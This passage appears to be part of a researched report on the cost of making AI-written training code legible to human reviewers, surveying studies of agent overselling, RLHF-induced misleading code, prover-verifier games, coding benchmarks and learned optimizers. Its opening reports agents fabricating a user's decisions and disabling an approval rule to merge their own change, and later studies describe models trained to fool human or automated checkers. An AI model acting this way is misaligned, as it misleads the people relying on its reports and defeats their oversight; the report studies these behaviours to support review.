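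Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of sessions. In one, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a product and record the answers in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The interview tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers, so the agent invented the user's decisions and committed them to the file. The user found out only because they couldn't remember being asked anything.

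The same thing could easily happen in a data recipe. An agent can write a plausible entry in a field like `reason_for_change` without having run an experiment. A reviewer should be able to trace the entry to the run logs, and the training system should write those logs itself so that the agent cannot edit them.

Transluce also found severe cases of agents weakening the checks on their own work in 1.9% of sessions. One agent that needed another reviewer's approval to merge a change switched off the approval rule, merged the change and switched the rule back on. This matters because the argument that tests and automated review are enough assumes that agents don't tamper with them.

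Both figures are uncertain. AI systems did most of the judging, and one user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks. But the figures may be too low, because the researchers counted a case as severe only when the transcript alone could prove it, and they found lies of omission hard to detect. Most of the sessions were probably ordinary software work, so the rate in training pipelines is unknown.

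AI agents may oversell their work more often when the tasks are harder. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes frequent overselling, but he says his own way of using agents probably makes it more common. He gives them very difficult tasks that are hard to check and lets them run unattended for a long time. Automated AI research is often done under similar conditions.

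Documentation can still be useful. Barba (2026), in *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI*, argues that good records take little effort for the first time, because an agent can draft a test or a note explaining a decision in seconds. Her example is a note recording why a team chose a compressed storage format, and which alternatives it rejected and why, so that someone who comes across the choice a year later can tell it was deliberate. But Barba says a person must read, correct and take responsibility for each draft. "A test you do not read is worthless," she writes, and she concedes that no document can stop a careless researcher from approving everything unread. Her essay is an opinion based on long experience with research code and offers no data.

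### Can code look right and still be wrong?

Reviewing gets harder if an AI system learns during training what reviewers tend to accept. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using models that are now old and small. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a form of post-training that rewards a model for answers people rate highly.

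For programming, Wen and colleagues used contest problems with an average of 34 tests each. They had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they imitated a human checker. Because people in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more money for correct judgements. The approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for programs from after the training, but the share of programs that were correct barely changed. The students accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs from before the training and 47.9% of those from after it. They spent slightly longer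 on the programs from after the training, so carelessness probably does not explain the increase.

The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity. In one case, the original model put its logic in a small function called `check`, and the students could easily find the error there. The trained model's answer to the same problem used nested loops and conditions with no separate functions. The students resorted to testing it, and it passed all the tests they wrote. It passed only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's answer.

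This is better evidence for readable code than against it, because people who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on simple tests, and training had rewarded the model for passing such tests.

In the other half of the experiment, a second model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 people had three minutes per question to judge whether it was right. After training, they accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers in one version of the experiment, up from 41.0%. The model had become better at inventing evidence and keeping its arguments consistent. An agent's written explanation for changing a data recipe is more like one of these arguments than like a program.

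The question-answering result has not held up well. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a critique published in ICLR Blogposts, reports that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that assigned rewards was not given the passages, so the first model could learn little except persuasion. When the critics supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, and the misleading effect disappeared. They re-ran only one of the two versions and did not repeat the study with human judges.

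The programming result is more reliable. The software also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, and its 384-token limit on answers may have pushed the model towards dense code. But the critique *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* says it would be somewhat surprising if such flaws explained most of the programming effect.

Wen and colleagues reply that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that they withheld the passages to imitate a human judge who has no time to read them. Even if the critics are right about the token limit, the experiment is a useful warning, because the limit may have made the code less readable although nobody set it to hide anything.

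Wen and colleagues' programs were unreadable and wrong. Code can also be perfectly readable and wrong, as in this invented example:

```python
def remove_near_duplicates(pages):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(pages))
```

The function is named as if it removes pages that are almost the same, but its single line of code removes only exact copies. If the same article appears on 300 websites with small differences, all 300 copies stay in the training data. The function has the lowest possible cyclomatic complexity and a clear name in whole words, so it would pass nearly any automatic readability standard. If developers trained a model to score well on such standards, it could learn to write more code like this.

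Misleading names turn up in AI-written code as well. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites an analysis of programs by Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, which found names that suggested the wrong algorithm. Simple code isn't reliably safe either. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 code samples written by people and by three language models. The AI-written code was generally simpler and more repetitive, but it contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities. Newer models have since replaced the ones studied and may do better.

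Readability still helps with the duplicate filter. A reviewer who looks past the name has one line to check, while a tangled version might take an hour. But a reviewer may trust a good name and skip that line. When a company plants faults to test its reviewers, it should therefore put some in functions with accurate-sounding names and tidy descriptions, because a reviewer who only skims will miss them.

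## What does it cost to make a model write readable code?

A model that has to make its work easy to check may do the work less well. Researchers call this loss of accuracy or performance the legibility tax. Experiments on AI-written code so far suggest the tax is fairly small, but the tests are too coarse to measure it precisely.

### The prover-verifier game

The clearest demonstration of the tradeoff between capability and readability used school maths problems instead of code. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) began by training a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for correct final answers, whether or not anyone could follow the working. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible,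 although the answers were still right.

The researchers then set up a game between two models. The prover writes a solution, and the verifier, a much smaller model, scores how likely it is to be correct. In the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The prover is instructed to be either "helpful" and write a correct solution that convinces the verifier, or "sneaky" and write a wrong one that does.

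Each round starts by training the verifier on correct and wrong solutions to problems with known answers. The prover then trains against that verifier. In the next round, both models restart from their original weights, but the verifier's training data now includes solutions from the latest provers, so it can learn to spot the sneaky prover's tricks.

Ideally, the helpful prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts all of them (completeness). The verifier would also reject every wrong solution that a sneaky prover of the same kind could write (soundness). Real models only approximate this ideal.

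The reward shows where a legibility tax can come from. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution, minus its average score for the batch of solutions to the same problem. The prover receives:

- V′, if V′ is above zero and the solution fits the role
- −V′, if V′ is above zero and the solution does not fit the role
- −1, if V′ is zero or below

Suppose the helpful prover writes three solutions to one problem. The first is correct with V′ = 0.5, the second is wrong with V′ = 0.3, and the third is correct with V′ = −0.8. Their rewards are 0.5, −0.3 and −1. The third solution is correct but earns less than the wrong one because the small verifier gave it a low score. Training therefore steers the prover away from correct methods that the verifier can't check.

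The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first. With this reward, the sneaky prover did not get consistently harder to train from round to round, so it was unclear whether the verifier was becoming more robust. They didn't test this version on people.

With the first reward, the helpful prover became substantially more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues plot the shortfall against the correctness-only model, called the legibility tax, but don't state its size.

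They also checked whether solutions that are legible to a small model are legible to people. They gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected about 16,000 judgements. People were slower and less accurate on solutions from the model trained for correctness alone. Solutions from the final helpful prover were as easy to judge as those from the starting model. In each round, the test left out about a third of the problems because a model had produced only correct or only wrong solutions to them. It therefore gives little evidence about very easy or very hard problems.

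When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they can't rule out badly chosen training settings. If this carries over to code, a predecessor whose work only has to satisfy an equally capable AI reviewer may have little incentive to keep it readable for people.

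The measured capability loss may be an overestimate, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a second model could turn the working into a readable version afterwards. The method also relied on problems with known answers, which a new data recipe doesn't have.

### Asking coding agents for cleaner code

SlopCodeBench, the benchmark behind the erosion and verbosity measures, gives more direct evidence about code. It has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and its own code from the previous checkpoint, but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files and must later extend it to five more languages.

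Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models with a prompt that only asked them to solve the specification. Erosion, the share of complexity in already complex functions, increased in 77% of runs, compared with 53% of human-run project histories. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly because the agent wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options.

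Two other prompts were then tested on three OpenAI models. The "anti-slop" prompt asked for documented code with related functions grouped together and no giant functions, and listed habits to avoid, such as heavy nesting and unusual defensive checks. The "plan-first" prompt asked the agent to plan, write a simple solution, make sure it was correct and then tidy it up, and included much of the same style advice.

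Orlanski and colleagues report pass rates as percentages, which the table below converts into numbers of checkpoints out of 196. A "strict" pass means the code passed every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, and a "core" pass means it passed the tests of the main functions at that checkpoint.

| Model | Prompt | Strict passes | Core passes | Erosion | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
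| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plain | 22 | 119 | 0.64 | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 22 | 112 | 0.42 | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 16 | 122 | 0.55 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain | 21 | 123 | 0.51 | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 18 | 120 | 0.28 | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 19 | 124 | 0.39 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Plain | 29 | 131 | 0.49 | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 18 | 124 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 16 | 132 | 0.29 | $1.61 |

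The code's structure improved a lot. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the average of 0.34 for 473 open-source Python projects. Its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21, close to the projects' average of 0.19. Across the three models and two prompts, the cost per checkpoint rose by an average of 12.1%.

The loss in correctness is much less certain. GPT-5.5's strict pass rate fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, a difference of only 11 checkpoints. Across all three models, strict passes fell by 14 with the anti-slop prompt, so GPT-5.5 accounts for most of the loss. A fourth model, MiniMax M2.7, went from 4 strict passes to 5 with the same prompt.

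A gap at least as big as 29 against 18 would occur by chance about 9% of the time if every checkpoint were an independent trial and the prompt had no effect. But the checkpoints aren't independent, because earlier tests still apply at later checkpoints, so a mistake at the second can make the code fail every one after it. GPT-5.5's 29 strict passes came from 18 problems, and its 18 passes under the anti-slop prompt came from 14 problems, so a few early mistakes could explain much of the difference. Orlanski and colleagues list only one run per configuration, so we don't know how much the count varies between runs of the same prompt.

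Still, strict passes fell in five of the six comparisons in the table and stayed level in the sixth, so the loss is probably real. With the plan-first prompt, core passes rose slightly while strict passes fell, so those agents built the main functions but failed more often on unusual inputs, errors or earlier features. This may be because both prompts discouraged extra defensive checks, some of which handle such cases, but that is a guess, since the published results don't break down the failures by prompt.

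With either prompt, the code started cleaner but then got worse at roughly the same rate as it did without one. The only exception was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt. A company that wanted its pipeline to stay readable would therefore have to keep cleaning it up.

In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) report a large experiment in which language models repeatedly refactored code for readability, which means rewriting it to be easier to read without changing what it does. Orlanski and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that code converges toward "structural attractors", forms that repeated editing tends to produce. This could help reviewers, who would get used to the style, as long as people find it easy to read. But Orlanski and colleagues also cite research in which repeated refinement introduced defects that tests missed, so a company would need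 to check the code again after each round of refactoring.

### What is left when budgets are equal

Many techniques for improving AI-written code call the model several times, while the baseline calls it once. An agent that writes a program, criticises it and rewrites it may therefore do better partly because it gets more attempts.

Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of such techniques and found that few gave the baseline an equal budget. Only 70 measured any aspect of quality other than the one the technique was meant to improve. Of 561 reported improvements in readability, speed or security, 257 came with better correctness and 27 with worse correctness, while for 161 the researchers did not report correctness. These counts are rough, partly because an AI system did the initial sorting and a second human checker disagreed with about a fifth of the entries in a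 sample.

Kadam then reran ten techniques on four models, with the same number of calls for each. The main baseline was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n separate answers to the same task and a ranking program keeps the best one. The ranker relied partly on static analysers, which scan code without running it and list problems such as unused variables. With n = 4, the model makes four independent attempts without any feedback.

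These are some of the results for Gemma 4 31B, one of Google's open-weight models. The figures are problems found per 1,000 lines, average complexity per function, and a readability score from 1 to 5 given by an AI judge:

| Technique | Calls | Problems per 1,000 lines | Complexity | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1 | 26.52 | 9.83 | 3.74 |
| Instruction to write good code | 4 | 24.73 | 8.94 | 4.03 |
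| Self-criticism and rewriting | 4 | 24.59 | 9.15 | 4.21 |
| Best-of-n | 4 | 19.23 | 8.86 | 4.48 |
| Analyser feedback loop | 4 | 10.19 | 9.01 | 3.94 |

Self-criticism removes about two problems per 1,000 lines compared with a single attempt, but it leaves about five more than four independent attempts do. Other techniques showed the same pattern, and much of their apparent gain came from their larger budgets. In a wider comparison on Gemma 4 31B, Kadam tested 66 published techniques. Only one beat best-of-n on its main target by more than the margin of error, fewer than the two or so expected by chance.

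When models wrote each program in a single call, an instruction to write good code raised the number of problems the analysers found by 4 to 7 per 1,000 lines on all four models, and the programs were 9% to 14% longer. This seems to contradict SlopCodeBench, where prompts cut erosion sharply for only about 12% more money. Much of the difference is probably due to the tasks. Short, self-contained programs have little structure to improve, but a SlopCodeBench agent can avoid a lot of tangled code by not putting every new feature into one function. The measures also differ, since erosion measures complexity and the analysers mostly flag style problems. Training pipelines are large and change constantly, so the SlopCodeBench result is probably the better guide for them.

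### A loss that disappeared on new problems

Correctness fell most on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems. In the analyser feedback loop, the model writes a program, receives the analyser's warnings and revises it. The system keeps a revision only if it passes the tests visible to the model. Even so, Gemma 4 31B's solve rate was 9.94 percentage points lower with the loop than with a single attempt, a difference of roughly 16 problems.

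But HumanEval+ is old and popular, and its problems were probably in the models' training data. If a model remembers a correct answer, revising it can introduce errors but can't raise the score. The losses appeared only on the two models that already solved about 96% of the problems on the first attempt, while the weakest model, at 81%, improved with every prompting, feedback or sampling technique.

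Kadam repeated the comparison on programming contests held after the models' training data ended. No technique differed from a single attempt by more than the margin of error, about six points. Seven techniques had lowered Gemma 4 31B's score on HumanEval+ by 7.7 to 11.1 points, but on the new contests they scored between 1.5 points below the single attempt and 2.9 points above it. The new comparison would have detected a loss as large as the one on HumanEval+, but it might have missed a loss of two or three points, which would matter to a company training a frontier model.

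Kadam cannot tell whether the HumanEval+ losses came from memorised answers or from scores so close to 100% that almost any change lowers them. Either way, 9.94 points is a poor estimate of how much performance a model loses on new work when it has to write readable code.

Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the four models, did score lower with some methods on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark of 113 software tasks in real code projects. When it planned first, used analyser feedback, criticised its own work or looked up examples, it scored 6.7 to 8.9 points (about eight to ten tasks) below its single attempt. These losses barely exceed the 6.7-point margin of error, but this setup is closer to frontier work than short Python exercises are. Simply telling the model to write good code did not cause a clear loss on DeepSWE.

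### Scores that improve when the code does not

It is hard to tell how much capability a model loses by writing readable code if the measure of readability is easy to game. The analyser feedback loop removed more than 60% of the maintainability problems on all four models that Kadam tested, but the AI judge rated the resulting code lower than the best-of-n code on every model. Two people also rated the code and scored every technique within 0.19 points of best-of-n on a five-point scale, a difference smaller than the margin of error.

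The studies in Kadam's review include worse cases. In one, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that passed CodeQL, a widely used code analyser. In another, an essentially empty program got a perfect maintainability score. In a third, a model rewarded only for code quality learned to write empty files and comments. AI judges are not a safe substitute either. One study found almost no relationship between an AI judge's readability scores for Python code and human scores (a correlation of 0.02 out of a possible 1).

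Kadam notes that stronger studies count a quality improvement only if the program also passes its tests, and they judge the result with a different measure from the one used as feedback. A legibility requirement could adopt both rules. If a predecessor uses a complexity checker while it writes, people or another tool should judge whether the code is readable. Otherwise the company could pay for better checker scores and still have code that reviewers can't follow.

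### Does conventional code also help the agents?

Requiring readable code might not reduce capability, and could even increase it. Agents have to read code before they change it, and code that is easy for people to read may also be easier for agents to work on.

In *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, Barnes (2026) recommends that scientific software use full words as variable names, small blocks of code that don't depend on distant files, and strict style rules that tests enforce. He argues that a model works better with code that resembles what it saw in training. The usual measure of this is perplexity, e raised to the power of the pretraining loss. If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and at one tenth it is 10. Unusual code has higher perplexity, and Barnes expects agents to make more mistakes with it.

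The argument is plausible, but Barnes, an astronomer, bases it on his own experience and other people's research and doesn't test it. Orlanski and colleagues have some relevant data, because SlopCodeBench agents must return to their own code with no memory of writing it, a situation in which clean code should help. But the correlation between erosion at one checkpoint and the pass rate at the next was −0.018, essentially zero. Erosion's correlation with the next checkpoint's cost was 0.167, so it accounted for about 3% of the variation in cost. The number of lines of code had a correlation of 0.502 with cost and accounted for about 25%.

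The prompt results suggest the same thing. If cleaner code had saved agents much effort later, the savings should have offset some of the cost of writing it, but the average cost per checkpoint still rose by 12.1%. However, the problems have only three to eight checkpoints, and a training codebase lasts for years, so the savings may take longer to appear. Neither result tests the narrower claim about familiar names and layouts, because erosion measures only how complexity is spread across functions.

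Better models also seem to write cleaner code without any special instruction. Across 13 current models, Kadam found that those that solved more new contest problems also wrote code with fewer maintainability issues, with a correlation of −0.96. This is more encouraging than the school maths experiment, in which training for correct answers alone made the solutions unreadable. The results may differ because developers of current models also reward code quality during training, because the tests are too short for unreadable habits to appear, or because the analysers miss whatever makes these programs hard for people to follow.

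### From test problems to training code

Agents working on training code, like those working on SlopCodeBench problems, return to the same files many times and add features that nobody planned for at the start. For that kind of work, a reasonable first guess is that an instruction to write readable code would raise agent costs by 12%, though that figure comes from small command-line tools and web services.

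The losses in correctness are harder to apply to training pipelines, because training code can pass every test and still produce a slightly worse model, for example when the learning rate is too low. If an agent left out a defensive check in a data filter, the filter might drop pages with an unusual text encoding and weaken the model in one language.

Slower code also means less training for the same money. Kadam found that telling Gemma 4 31B to write good code lowered its score from 78.11 to 68.91 on a benchmark that counts the processor instructions a program uses. Claude Opus 5.5's score rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. The programs in this test were short and ran on ordinary processors, so the results are weak evidence about code that coordinates thousands of AI chips. If a readable version of the training loop took even 3% longer per step, a 90-day run would take almost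 three extra days.

A company could reduce some of these drawbacks by requiring clean code only when a change enters the pipeline. The models in these experiments had to write it from the start. The company would then have to rewrite the changes worth keeping and check that the rewritten versions behave the same way. None of these experiments measured how much work that would take.

The school maths experiment tested people under time pressure, but neither coding experiment measured how quickly or accurately a person could find a fault in the cleaner code. We therefore know more about what it costs to lower an erosion score than about what it costs to produce changes a reviewer can understand.

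Every task in these experiments could be solved with ordinary code, and a person could in principle have written a readable solution. That isn't true of the learned parts of a training pipeline, such as neural-network data filters.

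## How much training performance comes from parts that people cannot read?

The learned components of a pipeline have no readable version, and some ordinary code runs more slowly when it is written to be readable. The strictest form of the requirement would ban the learned components and the faster, unreadable code.

A ban on an unreadable part of a training pipeline would lose the difference in performance between that part and its best readable substitute. Researchers usually publish the improvement over the previous method instead, so published gains tend to overstate what a company would lose.

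### Code that people rarely edit

Engineers write training code in languages such as Python, and a compiler translates it in stages into instructions for the chips. Engineers can inspect the intermediate code when debugging but seldom change it by hand.

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can edit programs. In the loop that *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes, a person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator that scores the result. Language models then propose edits. The system runs and scores each edited program, and puts the best ones into later prompts as starting points.

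One of AlphaEvolve's targets was attention, the operation a language model uses to draw on earlier words in a text. AlphaEvolve made the core of the compiled attention code 32% faster and the code around it 15% faster. Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the first figure as up to 32.5%.

This sped up running a finished model, not training it. Training also uses attention, so similar edits would probably help there, but we can't infer from the 32% by how much.

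The researchers could trust the new code without finding it clear because they compared every proposed edit with the original code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The code would still fail a strict readability rule, but it would pass a rule that accepted this kind of proof. The proof takes experts' time, and Novikov and colleagues do not report how much.

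A company might also keep some of the gain without the unreadable code. Novikov and colleagues suggest building the optimisations that AlphaEvolve found into compilers, where engineers could review each one once, as a rule that applies generally. Slides published by LLVM (2025), an open-source compiler project, describe a loop that could help. AlphaEvolve proposes a C++ rule for one of the compiler's decisions, and the tools measure the quality of the resulting programs. The first trial targeted program size, not speed.

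AlphaEvolve's documented gain in training came from a different kind of program. Chips multiply large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip's memory, the neighbouring operations and details of the compiler. AlphaEvolve found a rule for picking the size that made one important matrix program 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did. This shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. The overall gain was small because the program had taken up only about 5% of training time, judging from those two figures.

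The tiling rule changes how the chip divides up a multiplication, so a bad choice wastes time but doesn't change the result. The rule is ordinary code, and an engineer could probably tell what it does, though perhaps not why a certain tile size is fastest. Most legibility requirements would therefore allow it, and the 1% would not count as a loss.

These numbers come from searches with Gemini 2.0 models, which are now old. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did better with stronger language models, so a search today might find larger gains from readable or unreadable parts.

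### Update rules that are neural networks

In the simple training loop from the first section, each parameter changes by the learning rate times the gradient. The optimizer is the program that computes this change. Most developers use one that people designed, such as AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients, or the newer Muon, which also adjusts each matrix of updates as a whole. Each can be written in a few equations.

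A learned optimizer puts a small neural network in their place. In a common design that Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, describe, the network receives a few facts about each parameter, such as its gradient and the recent average of its gradients. It returns a direction d and a magnitude m, and the parameter then changes as follows:

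θ_new = θ_old − 0.001 · d · e^(0.001 · m)

If d is 2 and m is 100, the parameter falls by about 0.0022. That arithmetic is easy to check, but it is hard to explain why the network output 2 and 100, because researchers trained many small models with the network and adjusted it until those models learned faster.

An automated process might find better training rules than people have, but for years the results did not hold up on large models. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that VeLO, an earlier learned optimizer, took 4,000 months of chip time to train, roughly ten times the computing power used to train GPT-3, and still failed on models with more than 600 million parameters.

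Moudgil and colleagues trained an optimizer, Celo2, in 4.5 hours on one graphics chip, using pictures of 8 by 8 pixels. It then stayed stable while training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than anything it had learned from. They say in one place that it outperformed AdamW at this size and in another that it was competitive with AdamW, so its lead was probably small.

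Huang and colleagues improved the training method and compared the result with carefully tuned hand-designed optimizers. The improved Celo2 reached a lower loss than both AdamW and Muon on language models of 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon had the lowest loss at 1.3 billion. They also say that their learned optimizers carry over to different model sizes less well than strong hand-designed ones.

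The learned optimizer did better with images. The image model ViT-B/16 reached 76.42% accuracy with it and 74.03% with AdamW, while ResNet-50, an older design, reached 76.11% and 75.81%, respectively. The comparison did not include Muon, so it doesn't show whether a different readable optimizer would have matched the learned one.

Frontier language models are far larger than 1.3 billion parameters. On this evidence, a ban on learned optimizers would reduce their training performance little or not at all today. Even Celo2 is only partly learned, since its last step for matrices comes from Muon and the user sets the learning rate.

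The case for a learned rule is stronger in reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a loss function that uses rewards and the agent's own predictions to determine how the agent should change, and researchers usually write it as equations. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) instead had an automated process learn the rule in toy environments. They reported that the rule then reached "non-trivial performance" on Atari video games, which is a modest claim.

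Five years later, a team with the same first author made a much bigger rule, called DiscoRL. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe it in *disco rl*, the project page for a paper in Nature. A neural network defines the loss. The network started out random. Hundreds of agents learned with it in parallel, each in its own environment, while the researchers repeatedly estimated how well the agents were doing and adjusted the network to improve their performance. They discovered the first version of the rule on 57 Atari games and tested it on other games without further changes.

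The project page reports that DiscoRL beat or matched the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and that it improved as the researchers added more varied environments. The page gives no scores. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, a paper from November 2026, says the released version can match or surpass hand-designed objectives on three sets of games.

This kind of discovery takes a lot of experience. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), the first version of DiscoRL needed about 600 million steps in each Atari game, or 34.2 billion steps in all. *GREMLIN* repeats the procedure with less than a hundredth of that. Its agents also trained for much shorter periods, mainly for budget reasons, and the researchers did not establish that learning had levelled off by the end of training. It is therefore unclear how little experience a search would need to find a rule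 as strong as DiscoRL's.

People can partly explain what DiscoRL learned. Its agents make extra predictions that have no set meaning at the start, and the researchers found that some of these had come to signal large upcoming rewards. This gives a reviewer some idea of what information the rule uses, but it doesn't let anyone predict what the rule will do in a new situation, the way they could with an equation.

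Training game-playing agents is also very different from post-training a language model. If a learned rule worked much better than written ones in post-training, a strict readability requirement would reduce capability much more. It is unclear how well a readable rule from an equally large search would perform. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared ways of learning such algorithms and noted a severe lack of earlier comparisons.

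### Networks that choose the data

A ban on learned data filters would be the hardest to work around. A written rule can count the words on a page, but no short list of rules can separate a clear explanation of fractions from a confused one of the same length. A neural network can learn to do this roughly from examples rated by people or a stronger model.

There is a middle option, a filter that learns one number for every word. Suppose such a filter starts each page at −0.2, then adds 1.2 if the page contains "theorem" and 0.9 for "proof", and subtracts 1.5 for "click". A page with all three words gets a total of s = 0.4, which the filter turns into a probability that the page is good:

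p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.4)) ≈ 0.60

With a cut-off of 0.5, the filter keeps the page. No one will read all 50,000 word scores, but a reviewer can list the words that counted most against any page the filter threw out. The reviewer can also sort the table and discover, for example, that the filter penalises words from one dialect. A larger network would probably judge pages better, but would make that bias much harder to spot.

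A company could measure how much the larger network helps by training small models on the text that each filter keeps. Suppose a model needs 10 billion tokens to reach a certain test score when trained on text chosen by the network, and 12.5 billion when trained on text chosen by written rules. Using the written rules then wastes 20% of the training budget, since 10 ÷ 12.5 = 0.80.

The 20% figure is invented, and measuring the real one would be difficult. The filters keep different text, so the company can't just compare how well each model predicts its own data. If it compares benchmark scores instead, the result depends on the benchmark. A filter that keeps pages resembling exam questions will produce a model that scores well on exams but may be worse at conversation.

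The milder rule, which covers only the code and data behind a learned component, avoids the loss. Reviewers would read the rating instructions, a sample of the rated pages, and pages the filter removed. They would be checking the filter by its results, so they would catch common mistakes but could easily miss rare ones.

### Gains that people can read

Automated search can produce something readable. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched for a better optimizer among short programs instead of training a network. They started from AdamW and let the search insert, delete or change one line at a time, choosing from 45 common mathematical functions. Each search produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs. By the end, about 70% of the programs' lines had no effect on the result, and software could remove them automatically.

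The best program was still strange. With g for the gradient and v for a stored value, its main steps were:

- m = 0.101 · g + 0.899 · v
- v_new = −0.109 · g + 1.109 · m
- update = m ÷ √(m²)

Before these steps, the program limited the size of g and took its arcsine. Later it calculated a hyperbolic cosine and stored it in m, but this had no effect because the next step overwrote m without reading it.

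A little algebra clears up the rest. The square root of m² is the size of m without its sign, so dividing m by it gives +1 or −1. Putting the first line into the second gives v_new = 0.003 · g + 0.997 · v, an ordinary running average that changes very slowly. The researchers dropped the arcsine and the limit on g, and chose rounder numbers. Leaving out a standard term that shrinks the parameters, the finished optimizer, Lion, is:

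- update = sign(0.1 · g + 0.9 · m)
- m_new = 0.01 · g + 0.99 · m

Every parameter moves by the same amount at each step, and only the direction depends on the gradient. A student could implement this in a few minutes.

Chen and colleagues report that Lion cut the compute for pretraining an image model by up to a factor of five, and that it matched or beat Adam on language models while saving up to half the compute. These are best cases. On some large language datasets the difference from AdamW was not statistically significant, and Lion's advantage shrank with small batches. Lion is also old now, and the learned optimizers of 2026 compete mainly with Muon.

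Chen and colleagues had a practical reason to prefer programs, because researchers can measure a program's length and shorter programs often carry over better to larger tasks. They searched on small tasks that took at most 20 minutes on one chip, but wanted optimizers for tasks more than 10,000 times larger. Some candidates kept improving on the small tasks while getting worse on larger ones. If shorter programs generally carry over better, a preference for simplicity would sometimes make the successor better.

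Google's scheduler is the clearest case of a company choosing readable code on purpose. The scheduler, Borg, assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't take more jobs even if its processors are idle, so a bad assignment wastes hardware. AlphaEvolve found this rule for scoring each machine, where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory:

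score = −(c + m + m ÷ c + c ÷ m)

If a job would take 20% of the free processor capacity and 20% of the free memory on one machine, that machine's score is −(0.2 + 0.2 + 1 + 1) = −2.4. If it would take 50% and 10% on another machine, the score there is −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5) = −5.8. The job goes to the first machine, which scores higher. The last two terms add up to 2 when the two percentages are equal and to more when they differ, so machines where the job would take equal shares of both free resources tend to score higher.

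The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing resources across Google's fleet. Novikov and colleagues say that Google chose it over a deep reinforcement learning approach, which would have used a neural network to make the decision. The code performed better and was also easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy, so Google lost no performance by choosing the readable option. But a short formula had a good chance of doing well because this was one small decision with two inputs, and choosing training pages is much more complicated.

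People can directly instruct an automated search to favor simple programs. AlphaEvolve's users can have a language model grade each candidate for simplicity, then count the grade towards the candidate's score or discard candidates that aren't simple enough. Karpathy used a looser version of this when he told his autoresearch agent to prefer simplicity.

People can sometimes train a network first and write down what it learned afterwards. Reinforcement learning researchers trained a network to supply one term of an update rule, then studied it and used what they found to write a new rule as a closed formula. Both the network and the formula achieved state-of-the-art results at the time in simulated physics tasks.

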